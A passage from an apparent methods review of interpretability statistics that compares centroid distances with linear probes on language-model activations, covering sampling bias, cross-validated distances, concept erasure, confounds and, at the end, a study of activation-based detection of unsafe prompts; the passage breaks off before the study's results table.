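How researchers normalise tokens can also change a result. In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) estimated how many distinct states the residual stream passes through in 16 language models, based on the similarity between activations at different layers. They averaged activations over all tokens and compared each model with a reference value for layers with unrelated outputs. Fifteen models were 20 to 44% below the reference, while Gemma-3-12B was 17.6% above it. In Gemma, the norm of the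 first token spikes to 11 times the usual level at layer 7. When Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token to length one before averaging, Gemma fell below the reference like the others.

### Forty sentences in two small models

Bollepally and colleagues' comparison of idioms with conventional sentences has all of these problems. For each of the 40 sentences, they averaged the activations of all tokens at every layer, which gave vectors of 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B and 1,152 in Gemma-3-1B. At each layer, they used principal component analysis to reduce these vectors to coordinates along the 15 directions with the most variance. They used these coordinates for both the centroid distances and logistic regression with five-fold cross-validation.

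| | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | rises to 97.5% in layers 12 to 16 | highest at the input (85%), near chance at the end |
| Centroid distance | rises sharply early on, then levels off; highest at the output | rises to a peak at layer 25, then drops sharply at the output |

Bollepally and colleagues suggest that Gemma encodes the category in an increasingly nonlinear way, so that late layers still contain it but a linear probe can't detect it.

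Growing activations alone could explain the rising distance, but not the falling accuracy. Accuracy would stay level if the distance and the scatter grew by the same factor, so the scatter must have outgrown the distance, at least in the 15 coordinates that Bollepally and colleagues kept. High variance, which they also suggest, is therefore a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't require nonlinear encoding. In Gemma, the chosen coordinates changed a lot from layer to layer, so information about the category may have moved into some of the other 1,137, where a linear probe could still find it. These changes also mean that the distance curve adds up different coordinates at different layers.

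Gemma's 85% accuracy at the input means that the two sets of sentences use different words. The network hasn't run any attention at that point, so each vector is just an average of word embeddings, without word order or context. A decline from that level could mean that the wording becomes harder to read from the vectors in deeper layers, and need not involve the idea of an idiom.

Small samples make the details unreliable, but probably not the overall decline. An accuracy of 85% is 34 correct sentences out of 40, compared with about 20 for guessing, and luck is unlikely to produce such a gap. The recoveries in Gemma's middle layers are less certain, because near chance accuracy, luck typically shifts the count by about three sentences. Each probe also has only 32 training sentences for its 15 coordinates. Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem implies that a flat boundary can perfectly separate 32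 points in 15 dimensions half the time, even if coin flips decide the labels.

Averaging over tokens may have affected the Llama results. Gahtan and colleagues found that in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the norm of the first token's vector reaches 310 times the usual level at layer 2. This token is a marker that the tokenizer puts before every text, and its vector is the same for every sentence because it can't depend on later tokens. But its share of the average depends on the number of tokens. If an ordinary token's vector has norm 1, the marker contributes a vector of norm 310/4 = 77.5 to the average for a text of four tokens, including the marker, and 310/5 = 62 for a text of five. The difference is about 15 times the norm of an ordinary token's vector, so if idioms were on average one token shorter than conventional sentences, that alone could dominate the centroid distance.

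Llama's curve jumps in the early layers and then stays almost flat, much as such a token would make it do. Bollepally and colleagues don't say whether they left the marker out, and the spike may be smaller in the 1B model. Comparing the two sets' token counts, or scaling each token's vector to length one before averaging, would show whether the token explains the curve.

Their supplement does contain a corrected distance, Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two class averages along one coordinate by the standard deviation. The best coordinate has a d of 1.94 in Llama and 1.24 in Gemma. This supports their view that Llama distinguishes the sentences better, but the values are averages over all layers, so we can't tell from them whether separation grows with depth.

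### The drop at Gemma's output

Bollepally and colleagues interpret the sudden drop after layer 25 as a loss of separation just before the model produces its output. A simpler explanation is that the software may have normalised the last hidden state. They obtained both models from Hugging Face, which hosts models and maintains the most widely used library for running them. *Model outputs*, a page of the library's documentation, warns that some models apply normalisation to the last hidden state before returning it.

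Gemma 3 appears to be one of them. A copy of the library's Gemma 3 code on Hugging Face stores the stream before each layer runs, and once more after the last layer and the final normalisation. Gemma-3-1B has 26 layers, so state 25 is the raw stream after 25 layers, while state 26 is the stream after all 26 layers and the final normalisation. The raw output of the last layer is not stored. If Bollepally and colleagues used these states, as seems likely, the last point on their curve is on a different scale from the others.

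The change in units would be large. Sadeghi and Becker's figures for Gemma-3-12B imply a typical deviation of 60 to 85 along each coordinate, and normalisation reduces the root mean square of the coordinates to 1 before the gains apply. The distance could fall sharply even if the classes overlapped no more than before. In LLaMA-3.1-8B the typical deviation is only about 0.1, so normalisation would enlarge the activations. If the library handles Llama the same way, this difference might explain why Llama's distance is highest at the output while Gemma's drops. Both figures come from layers near the middle of larger models, so they are only a rough guide.

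Dividing the last distance by the average norm wouldn't fully correct the curve, because the final normalisation's gains also change the coordinates' relative sizes. In the Gemma 2 model from the emotion study, the learned weights of this normalisation range from about −1 to 81.5. Researchers who want to include the last layer should capture its output before the normalisation.

### Replotting the Bloom's taxonomy curves

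In the Bloom's taxonomy study, probe accuracy levels off at around 90% while the centroid distances keep rising. A 10% error rate leaves plenty of room for improvement. For two Gaussian classes, 90% accuracy corresponds to centroids 2.6 standard deviations apart, and doubling that separation would raise accuracy to 99.5%. If the distances between levels had doubled relative to the scatter, most of the confusion between neighbouring levels should have disappeared.

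The plateau is therefore some evidence that separation does not keep growing. It isn't conclusive, because some questions may have the wrong label, and a probe trained on about 940 questions may not find the best boundary in thousands of dimensions. But growth in scale could easily account for the rising distances.

Raimondi and Gabbrielli could check whether separation grows with depth using the activations they already have. For each pair of neighbouring levels at each layer, they would compute the two centroids from half of the questions and draw the line through them. They would then project the other half onto that line and divide the distance between the projected class means by the within-class standard deviation of the projections. This doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, a ratio of r corresponds to a nearest-centroid accuracy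 of Φ(r/2).

If the ratio stays flat after layer 5 while the raw distance grows, the increase is only due to scale. If the ratio grows too, deeper layers do separate the levels further, and we would then need to explain why the probes don't improve.

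## How many examples each measure needs

The check proposed for the Bloom's taxonomy curves finds the centroids with one half of the questions and measures the gap with the other half, because using the same questions for both would inflate the gap. The centroids of two samples of texts almost always lie some distance apart, even if both samples come from the same class. With thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples, that distance can easily exceed the one the researcher wants to measure.

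### Two random groups of questions

Let a and b be the true centroids, the averages over all the texts of each class that the researcher might have collected. A sample of n_A texts from class A has the centroid a + e_A, where e_A is the sampling error. Averaging n_A independent texts divides the variance of every coordinate by n_A, so the squared length of e_A is tr(S_A)/n_A on average, where S_A is the covariance matrix of class A and tr is the trace. The same holds for class B.

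With d = a − b and e = e_A − e_B, the squared distance between the sample centroids is

‖d + e‖² = ‖d‖² + 2 d·e + ‖e‖²

The middle term is as often positive as negative and averages zero. The last term is a square, so it can't cancel out. If the two samples are independent, the result is

average squared distance = ‖a − b‖² + tr(S_A)/n_A + tr(S_B)/n_B

Suppose the activations of the 188 questions in each Bloom level have 4,096 independent coordinates with a variance of 1, and two levels don't differ at all. The squared distance between their measured centroids then averages 2 × 4,096/188 = 43.6, so the centroids are about 6.6 apart. A true distance of 2 would let a linear rule tell the levels apart with 84% accuracy, but it would raise the measured distance only to about 6.9.

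The Mahalanobis distance has the same problem. It equals the centroid distance in this example because every direction has a variance of 1. A researcher who put 6.6 into Φ(D/2) would conclude that a linear rule could tell two identical classes apart with 99.95% accuracy.

The trace cancels in the scaled centroid distance, so chance alone produces a distance of about √(2/n) with n examples per class, regardless of the number of dimensions. This floor is 0.10 for 188 examples and 0.32 for 20, the number of idioms in Bollepally and colleagues' study. For Henry's 250 texts per side, it is about 0.09, so chance can't explain a peak of 1.17.

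The raw floor also rises when activations grow. If every standard deviation is ten times larger at a later layer, the trace is a hundred times larger and the floor rises from 6.6 to 66. The distance between two random groups of questions would therefore grow with depth, much as the distance between Bloom levels does. Dividing by the spread removes this trend but leaves a constant floor of 0.10.

Unequal class sizes can distort comparisons between pairs of classes. With 20 examples in one class and 188 in the other, the floor in the example is 15, so a rare class can look far from all the others just because it has few examples. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes a similar effect in brain recordings, where differences in noise between conditions can create a spurious pattern of distances.

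### Shuffled labels at every layer

The most direct way to find the floor is to measure it by shuffling the questions. The researcher pools the questions from two levels, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and computes the distance between the groups' centroids at every layer. Repeating this a thousand times gives the distances that chance alone produces at each layer. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one, as Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016) explain in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*.

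The bias adds to the squared distance, so the researcher should subtract the squares and then take the square root. In the example, 6.9² − 6.6² is about 4, which gives the true distance of about 2, whereas 6.9 − 6.6 gives only 0.3.

The shuffles have to match how the texts were written. The two texts in each of Henry's pairs, for example, probably share much of their activation. That shared part cancels when a researcher subtracts one centroid from the other, so the real floor is lower than √(2/n). Swapping labels only within pairs preserves this cancellation, which shuffling across all the texts would lose.

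Shuffling the labels tests only whether they are related to the activations. It doesn't show whether that relation comes from wording, such as the typical verbs of each Bloom level. It also doesn't show how much a probe can memorise, which control tasks measure.

### Multiplying the differences from two halves

Neuroscientists have dealt with this bias for years because they compare noisy measurements of brain activity patterns. They usually correct for it with a cross-validated distance, which Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016) analyse in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*.

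To apply it to activations, a researcher splits each class at random into two halves. Subtracting the centroid of B from the centroid of A in the first half gives a vector d₁, and doing the same in the second half gives d₂. The estimate of the squared distance is the dot product of the two vectors:

d₁·d₂ = (d + e₁)·(d + e₂) = ‖d‖² + d·e₁ + d·e₂ + e₁·e₂

The errors e₁ and e₂ come from different texts, so they are independent and e₁·e₂ averages zero. The terms d·e₁ and d·e₂ also average zero, which leaves the true squared distance. In the ordinary squared distance, the error is multiplied by itself, so that term does not average zero.

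The estimate can be negative. If d₁ is (1, −2) and d₂ is (−1, 1), their dot product is −3. A true squared distance can't be negative, but the negative estimates have to be kept, because replacing them with zero would bring back the upward bias. *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* points out that when the true distance is zero, the estimates scatter symmetrically around zero. A curve of cross-validated distances therefore has a meaningful zero at every layer, unlike a curve of raw distances.

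Splitting the data makes the distance estimate somewhat less precise. Diedrichsen and colleagues derive a formula for the estimate's variance, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4 for the example with a true squared distance of 4. The ordinary squared distance has a smaller standard deviation, about 1.0, but its mean is 47.6.

Averaging over many random splits recovers most of the lost precision. The average over all possible splits works out to exactly

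‖â − b̂‖² − tr(Ŝ_A)/n_A − tr(Ŝ_B)/n_B

where the hats mark estimates from the full sample. So a researcher can skip the splitting and simply subtract the bias, using covariances computed with n − 1 in the denominator.

Caplette and Lippé (2026) discuss an equivalent method, called within-class correction, in *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis*. It subtracts the average squared distance between examples of the same class from the average squared distance between examples of different classes. In their simulations it was usually more accurate than splitting the data into halves, and they suggest using it where computing time allows. It takes very little computation for activations because it needs only the centroids and the traces.

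All of these corrections assume independent examples. Suppose the 188 questions of a level were 47 questions in four paraphrases each. Random halves would then contain paraphrases of the same question, so e₁ and e₂ would be correlated and the bias would partly return. Keeping all paraphrases of a question in the same half avoids this correlation.

The method also works for the Mahalanobis distance if the researcher first whitens the activations, usually with a shrunken covariance. *Representational models* notes that the result is unbiased only if the covariance estimate is correct, which is hard to achieve with 188 examples and 4,096 dimensions.

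Unlike classifier accuracy, a distance has the advantage of no upper limit. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, a classifier could use brain activity to tell fingers apart with close to 100% accuracy, which left little room to detect changes. The study therefore added cross-validated distances between recording sessions.

### A boundary for any labelling

The matching problem for trained probes is that they can fit even random labels when dimensions outnumber examples. To see why, suppose a researcher has 376 activations, 188 from each of two levels, and labels them 1 and −1. A probe that satisfies

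w·h + b = label

for all 376 activations classifies them perfectly. That is 376 linear equations, and with 4,096 weights plus b there are 4,097 unknowns. If the points are in general position, which here means that no point lies on the line, plane or larger flat surface through the others, a solution exists for every possible labelling. (Two identical texts with opposite labels would break the condition.)

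Accuracy on the training examples is then 100% for the real labels and for every shuffle, so comparing the two can't show whether the classes differ. Rosenblatt and colleagues point out that when a test uses training accuracy, its power to detect a difference falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows.

The nearest-centroid rule can overfit even though its weights aren't trained, because each training example pulls its class's centroid towards itself. In the example with 4,096 equal variances, the rule would classify about 99.95% of its training examples correctly even if the labels were random. The inflated Mahalanobis distance gave the same figure for the same reason.

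Held-out accuracy avoids this bias but errs in the other direction. A probe with few training examples finds a poor boundary, so its score understates how separable the classes are. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, give a formula for Fisher's discriminant when the covariance is known. With p dimensions, n training examples per class and a true Mahalanobis distance of D,

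expected accuracy = Φ( (D/2) / √(1 + 2p/(nD²)) )

The formula becomes exact as p and n grow in proportion. The table applies it to the example, where the best possible rule is 84% accurate if the true distance is 2.

| Examples per class | Centroid distance, no true difference | Centroid distance, true distance 2 | Held-out accuracy, true distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 54% |
| 188 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 61% |
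| 1,000 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 72% |
| 5,000 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 80% |

With 20 examples per class, the measured distance between centroids is ten times the true distance, while the probe is barely better than guessing. Both numbers are far from their true values, and a researcher who trusted them might conclude that the network encodes the category nonlinearly.

Real activations are usually easier to separate than this. Raimondi and Gabbrielli's probes reached about 90% accuracy with fewer than 160 training questions per level, which would be very hard if the levels differed only slightly and the spread were equal in thousands of directions.

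### Reporting the best layer

Researchers often compute a score at every layer and report the highest, which favours layers that scored well by chance. Suppose a model doesn't represent a category at any of its 32 layers, and a researcher tests a probe at each layer on 100 held-out examples. Each probe's accuracy has an expected value of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. If the layers were independent, the highest accuracy would be about 60% on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, but it doesn't disappear.

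Which layer first passes a threshold also depends partly on chance. With 1,128 test questions, a layer with a true accuracy of 89% has roughly a one in seven chance of scoring at least 90%. If accuracy rises slowly around the threshold, an onset such as layer 2 or layer 4 could therefore be off by a layer or more.

The researcher can choose the layer on one set of examples and report its score on another. Alternatively, they can repeatedly shuffle the labels, retrain the probes at all layers, and record the best held-out score each time, then compare the real best score with these. This second method follows from an argument by Ramdas and colleagues that shuffling should cover the whole procedure. They say that shuffling only the test labels shows whether one particular classifier beats chance, but not whether the training procedure would have found an equally good one by luck.

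The same approach works for distances if the researcher first divides the distance at each layer by its typical shuffled value. Otherwise, the largest distance will usually come from the layer with the longest activations.

### Accuracy and distance as tests

Both measures can also be used to test whether two classes differ at all. Statisticians have compared these tests by their power, the probability of detecting a real difference when the false-alarm rate is fixed, usually at 5%.

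Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) derived the power mathematically in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing*, the final version of the 2016 paper. They assumed two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to the number of examples, and a difference between the classes so small that even the best classifier approaches chance. The accuracy test trains Fisher's discriminant on half of the data and checks whether it beats chance on the other half. They compared this test with Hotelling's, which uses the squared Mahalanobis distance between the sample centroids.

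The power of both tests depends in the same way on the sample size, the number of dimensions and the separation, but the accuracy test needs at least √π (about 1.77) times as many examples. Kim and colleagues found the same factor when they compared the accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule with a test based on the squared centroid distance. Simulations with 200 examples per class and 200 dimensions matched the theory closely.

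In the example with a true distance of 2 and 188 examples per class, a test on the centroid distance would detect the difference about 99% of the time. A test on the accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule, with half of the data used for training, would detect it about 74% of the time. This higher detection rate is a reason to use centroid distance, provided the researcher compares the distance with the right floor.

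Rosenblatt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They generated 1,000 datasets of 40 examples in 23 dimensions for each condition and ran every test with 300 shuffles. Tests on the difference between means usually had more power than tests on accuracy. One reason is that accuracy on 40 examples can take only a few dozen values, so a slight improvement in separation often leaves it unchanged. (They also mention a factor of 6.3 in sample size, but they deduced it from the 2016 paper, and the final version gives 1.77.)

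They then analysed brain scans of about 200 people who had each heard 20 vocal and 20 non-vocal sounds. The test on means found 1,232 brain regions that responded differently to the two kinds of sound. The test on a support vector machine's accuracy found 441, including 399 that the test on means also found.

These results don't directly apply to comparing centroid distance with a tuned probe. Kim and colleagues always compared a classifier with the distance that makes the same correction for spread, and they assumed that no direction has a vastly larger variance than the others. If one of the 4,096 coordinates in the example had a variance of 4,096, half of the total, chance variation in the squared centroid distance would be 64 times larger. The test would then detect the true difference hardly more often than it raises false alarms, but a probe could learn to give that coordinate almost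 no weight.

Rosenblatt and colleagues' simulations show a related exception. When the classes differed along a low-variance direction, tests on means had no clear advantage over tests on accuracy. Tests that used the covariance without shrinking or simplifying it did best. If concepts tend to lie in low-variance directions, as Acharya and colleagues found, this exception may be common in language models.

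The accuracy test is at a disadvantage partly because it counts only right and wrong answers. In *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, Kim, Lee and Lei (2018) instead measured how far a classifier's predicted probabilities depart from the overall share of each class. They proved that, with Fisher's discriminant as the classifier, this test has the same power as Hotelling's test to detect small differences between means. Researchers who already have a probe could apply the same idea to its probabilities and compare the result with those from shuffled labels.

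A powerful test isn't necessarily a good measure of separation. With 10,000 examples per class in the original example, a true distance of 0.5 would be so far above the shuffled distances that no plausible number of shuffles would produce a match, but the best possible linear rule would still misclassify 40% of new examples.

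## Whether agreement between the two counts as independent evidence

Researchers who report centroid distances alongside probe accuracy usually want the distances to confirm the probe's result. Raimondi and Gabbrielli find the layer where probe accuracy reaches 90% and support this result by noting that the centroids start to move apart at around the same depth. This agreement is useful evidence if the centroids could easily have coincided despite the probe's success. But a theorem about linear classifiers shows that the probe's success usually guarantees some distance between the centroids, which makes the agreement much weaker evidence.

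### When every linear classifier fails

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) wanted to edit a network's activations so that no linear classifier could recover a concept such as gender from them. To do this, they had to know exactly when linear classification fails.

Their theorem compares two kinds of predictor. A linear predictor gives each class a score, which is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a constant. A constant predictor gives the same scores for every activation. For two equally common classes, the best constant prediction is 50% for each, which gives a cross-entropy (the loss that logistic regression minimises) of log 2, or about 0.693. The theorem covers all convex losses, meaning those for which the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses. These include cross-entropy, squared error and the loss used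 in support vector machines.

Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same centroid. Both conditions hold exactly when no coordinate of the activations correlates with the labels.

If all the class centroids are equal, then for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well. Replacing each activation with its class centroid gives every example its class's average scores, because the scores are linear. Since the loss is convex, this replacement can't increase the average loss. When the centroids are equal, the replacement also gives every example the same scores, so the predictor becomes constant.

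For the other direction, suppose two equally common classes have centroids a and b, and d = a − b is not zero. Start logistic regression with all weights at zero, so that it predicts 50% for everything. With y = 1 for class A and y = 0 for class B, the slope of the expected cross-entropy with respect to the weights is

average of (½ − y)·h = ¼(a + b) − ½a = −d/4

The slope isn't zero, so a small step of the weights along d lowers the loss below 0.693, and the constant predictor wasn't the best after all. A logistic regression that starts from zero and follows this slope takes its first step exactly along the line between the centroids. (The proof in *LEACE* covers any number of classes.)

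Belrose and colleagues also tested this on BERT's vectors for short biographies. After they made the centroids for men and women equal, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. Accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

### What the distance adds once a probe has succeeded

In the full population, meaning all the texts of each class that a researcher might have collected, the class centroids differ if and only if some linear probe beats a constant prediction. So if a linear probe's loss on new examples is reliably lower than that of a constant prediction, a researcher can conclude that the centroids differ without measuring them.

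A result supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents Bloom levels or only the verbs typical of each level. A probe can succeed in either case, and once it has, the class centroids must differ. Finding that they differ therefore doesn't help the researcher decide between the two explanations.

The theorem doesn't specify how far apart the centroids are. If they differ by a hundredth of a standard deviation in Gaussian classes with equal spread in every direction, the best linear rule is right 50.2% of the time. Almost any two collections of texts probably differ at least that much, so there is little point in asking whether the distance is zero. In a finite sample, sampling error means it is almost never zero anyway. The distance and the probe can meaningfully disagree only about the amount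 of separation.

### Corrected distances as trained probes

Correcting the distance for spread makes its size more informative, but it also makes the distance more like a probe. Take the weights of Fisher's discriminant, w = S⁻¹d, where S is the within-class covariance. The average scores of the two classes are

w·d = d·S⁻¹d = D²

apart, where D is the Mahalanobis distance. The variance of the scores within a class is w·Sw, which also equals D², so their standard deviation is D. The classes are therefore D²/D = D standard deviations apart.

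The Mahalanobis distance between two class centroids equals the separation that a fitted linear discriminant achieves. This follows from algebra, so it holds even if the classes aren't Gaussian. If a researcher estimates the centroids and covariance from a set of examples, the distance equals the discriminant's separation on its own training data, which is the kind of score that researchers distrust in a probe.

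Whitening with the covariance of all examples, as Belrose and colleagues do in their editing method, leads to another familiar classifier. Suppose the classes are the same size and a researcher predicts the labels, coded as 1 and −1, from the activations by ordinary least squares. If R² is the share of the labels' variance that this regression explains, then

distance after whitening = 2R, with R² = D²/(D² + 4)

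A Mahalanobis distance of 2, for example, corresponds to an R² of 0.5 and a whitened distance of 1.41.

For small samples, the formula can give the same distance for real and random labels. With 376 questions from two Bloom levels and 4,096 coordinates, least squares can fit any labels perfectly, so R is 1. The covariance has no ordinary inverse here, but with a pseudo-inverse the whitened distance is exactly 2 at every layer, for the real labels and for every equal split into random groups. A plot of this distance across layers would be a flat line with no information about the network.

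The number of quantities a researcher has to estimate shows how quickly the corrections give up the simplicity of an average.

| Measure, for 4,096 coordinates | Estimated in addition to the centroids |
|---|---|
| Centroid distance | nothing |
| Scaled centroid distance | 1 average trace |
| Distance after standardising each coordinate | 4,096 variances |
| Mahalanobis distance | 8,390,656 variances and covariances |

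A logistic probe for two classes has only 4,097 parameters. Shrinking the covariance also requires choosing how much to shrink it, much like choosing the penalty for a probe. A corrected distance can still be the better measure of separation, but it also requires fitting and tuning.

### Classes with the same centroid

Both linear probes and centroid distances can miss a category. Suppose class A has clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B has clusters of the same size at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). In this exclusive-or layout, the class depends on whether the two signs match. Both centroids are at (0, 0), so the distance between them is zero with or without correction, and logistic regression does no better than assigning every point a 50% probability. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, so a nonlinear probe can classify every point correctly.

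Later parts of a network could do this too. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show that two linear classifiers in a row are enough. The first has four outputs, with weights proportional to (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and its highest output identifies a point's quadrant. The second converts the quadrant into a class. Picking the highest output is a nonlinear step, so the pair can do what neither classifier could do alone.

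They tried this on BERT's vectors for biographies, after an earlier erasure method had removed most of the linear information about gender. They trained the two classifiers together to recover gender, and the intermediate classifier could group the biographies in any way. Four to eight intermediate labels were enough to recover gender almost completely.

A larger test comes from He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. They took activations from four image models for photographs of faces, each labeled with attributes such as smiling, and used the method from *LEACE* to make the centroids of an attribute equal. They then trained new probes and tested them on photographs of other people. Averaged over 85 combinations of attributes, linear probes reached AUROCs of only 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the model, while small neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903. (The linear probes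 did slightly better than chance because the centroids were equal only on the photographs used to fit the edit.)

A lot of information can remain even when the centroids coincide. But He and colleagues created this situation by editing the activations, so their result doesn't show that it is common in unedited activations.

Linear structure is clearly enough to distinguish some categories. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear probes and small neural networks to tell whether a sentence was in English, Spanish, Chinese, French or German. They used the last token's activation at all 268 layers across six models, with 5,000 training sentences per language. The neural networks outperformed the linear probes by less than one percentage point on average. In five of the six models, the difference was at most half a point in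 either direction.

The exception was GPT-OSS-20B, where the neural networks were ahead by about 4.5 points overall and by 8.5 points for Chinese. The average therefore hides one model in which nonlinear structure may matter. The neural networks may also have been undertrained. They should be able to imitate a linear probe, yet they scored lower in several cases, which has to be a matter of training and not of information in the activations. (The paper's introduction gives the linear probes' average accuracy as 99.8%, but the averages per model in its results are between 85.5% and 96.2%.)

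Kim and Lee didn't measure centroid distances. Language is also a fairly easy category to identify, since most words in a sentence indicate it. It would be risky to conclude from their result that linear probes or centroids are sufficient for a category like the truth of a statement.

### Accurate rules without a difference in means

The theorem applies to convex losses, and accuracy isn't one, because an error counts the same whether the example is just over the boundary or far beyond it.

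Suppose activations have a single coordinate. In class A it is 1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. In class B it is −1 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1. Both classes average zero, so the distance between their centroids is zero, but a threshold at zero classifies 90% of examples correctly.

Logistic regression wouldn't find this threshold. If it gives the coordinate a weight of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644 for nine out of ten examples but rises to 1.241 for the rest, so the average rises to 0.704. With enough data, the fitted weight is zero. The exclusive-or layout has the same property to a lesser degree, because a straight line that cuts off one of the four clusters is right 75% of the time.

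In real activations, the outliers would hardly ever cancel the other examples exactly. But a few tokens with massive activations could make the distance between the centroids much smaller or larger than the distance between the bulk of one class and the bulk of the other.

He and colleagues point out the corresponding problem for AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the examples. A linear score can still be informative by this measure when the centroids are equal. In the example with 1 and −9, using the coordinate as the score gives an AUROC of 0.81. But a fully fitted logistic regression gives every example the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it. He and colleagues warn that this 0.5 is guaranteed by construction on the data used for the edit, so it is not evidence about new data.

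Accuracy can also be perfect when the loss is barely lower than that of a constant prediction. In an example from Ravfogel and colleagues, a classifier always gives the correct label a probability just above one half. If that probability is 51%, the classifier makes no errors, but its loss is 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a constant prediction. Training an unpenalised logistic regression would push the probability higher, because larger weights would lower the loss further. A heavy penalty can keep the weights small, so the probe's loss may understate how well the classes are separated.

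### Shared labels and shared confounds

Raimondi and Gabbrielli are right that their centroid analysis works without a probe, but it uses the same questions, labels and last-token activations as the probe. A mistake in any of these affects both results.

If 10% of the labels in two equally large classes are wrong at random, the distance between the centroids shrinks by a fifth, and a probe that always finds the true class scores only 90% against those labels. Systematic mistakes, like the one in Henry's pairs for moral valence, are worse because they may not lower the distance or the accuracy.

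Confounds can also produce agreement. Raimondi and Gabbrielli combined student queries with questions from EduQG. They argue that this variety helps keep the probes from relying on one style of question. It does so only if the mix of sources is similar at every level, and they don't report how many questions at each level came from each source.

Suppose the network responds to the style of a source but not to the Bloom level. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of two levels' questions that come from EduQG, and let m₁ and m₀ be the average activations of questions from EduQG and from the other source. Then the difference between the levels' centroids is

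a − b = (p_A − p_B)(m₁ − m₀)

If one source supplies 80% of the examples at one Bloom level and 30% at the other, and the two sources' centroids are 10 apart, the levels' centroids are 5 apart. A probe that detects only the source is right 75% of the time. The distance and the probe agree, but both reflect the source rather than the Bloom level. The same formula applies to length and to verbs typical of each level, which probably explain much of the 73% accuracy that a classifier reached from word frequencies alone.

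He et al. give a medical example of separating a category from a known confound. They studied 19,237 chest X-rays, some of which show a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and some a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. A pneumothorax appears in 88% of the images with a tube but only 11% of those without one. Using the diagnosis alone to rank images by the presence of a tube would therefore give an AUROC of 0.886. Probes for the tube on the activations of an X-ray model reached 0.934. They still reached 0.870 among images with the same diagnosis, so the model also encodes the tube itself.

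The same comparison within groups works for centroids if the researcher splits the examples by the suspected confound and computes the distance between the class centroids separately in each group. This works only for confounds the researcher has thought of and labeled, and the groups can get very small. For example, only about 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a pneumothorax.

A confound can also hide a real difference. In the example with two sources, suppose the Bloom level itself shifts activations by 5 in the opposite direction. The centroids then coincide, although the levels differ within each source. He et al. proved a similar result for a setting where the presence of a tube is associated with the diagnosis. If the overall centroids with and without a tube are equal but those of the two diagnoses differ, tube status must still correlate with the activations within at least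 one diagnosis. They checked this on X-rays for which they had made the overall tube centroids exactly equal. Logistic regression that was also given the diagnosis still detected a weak signal, with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 for tube status within the two diagnoses.

### Problems with the fit

A centroid check is more useful for finding problems with how a researcher fitted the probe. If a flexible probe does well on its training examples but the distance between the centroids is no larger than for shuffled labels, the probe has probably memorised the examples or found nonlinear structure. Testing it on held-out examples would help tell these apart. If the probe's accuracy changes a lot with the penalty, the uncorrected distance gives a comparison that doesn't depend on the penalty.

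The theorem also helps when a linear probe fails. If the distance is clearly above the shuffled ones but the probe's loss is no better than a constant predictor's, some linear predictor must do at least slightly better than the constant. The researcher may need more examples or a different penalty, or the optimiser may have stopped too early. The centroids may also differ mainly in directions with so much scatter that even the best linear probe would gain almost nothing.

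Centroid distances can be small even where a probe separates the classes well. In Llama, Raimondi and Gabbrielli's linear probe already classifies 90% of new questions correctly at layer 4, just before the distances between Bloom levels begin to rise sharply at about layer 5. They interpret the small early distances as a sign that the levels are still "highly entangled" there, but a linear boundary couldn't sort the questions that accurately if they were. The distances are more likely small because all activations are small in the early layers.

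## Which measure holds on new data and tracks what the model uses

A probe's held-out accuracy usually comes from new examples of a familiar dataset, so a cue that runs through the whole dataset can inflate it. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) used a harder test, holding out entire datasets to compare how well centroids and trained probes recognise unsafe prompts to chatbots. The centroids' performance dropped less on the unfamiliar data.

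### Safe and unsafe prompts

Sim and Park used nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. Their prompts came from seven safety benchmarks, which label each prompt as safe or unsafe. At every layer, they took the activation of the prompt's last token, before the model had written any of its reply, and computed three scores from it:

- The centroid score is the distance to the unsafe centroid minus the distance to the safe one.
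- The nearest-neighbour score compares the average cosine distance to the eight closest unsafe training prompts with that to the eight closest safe ones.
- The third score comes from a logistic regression trained at that layer.

Each prompt then has three curves of scores across the layers. Sim and Park summarise each curve with 13 numbers, such as the last score, the lowest score and the share of layers on the unsafe side, and train a final logistic regression on these summaries. So even the centroid-only version has to be trained, but it has only 13 weights and a constant to fit.

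The table gives the AUROC of each version, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the last two columns, Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks and tested on the seventh. They picked the three hard benchmarks (BeaverTails, ToxicChat and PKU-SafeRLHF) before comparing any methods.

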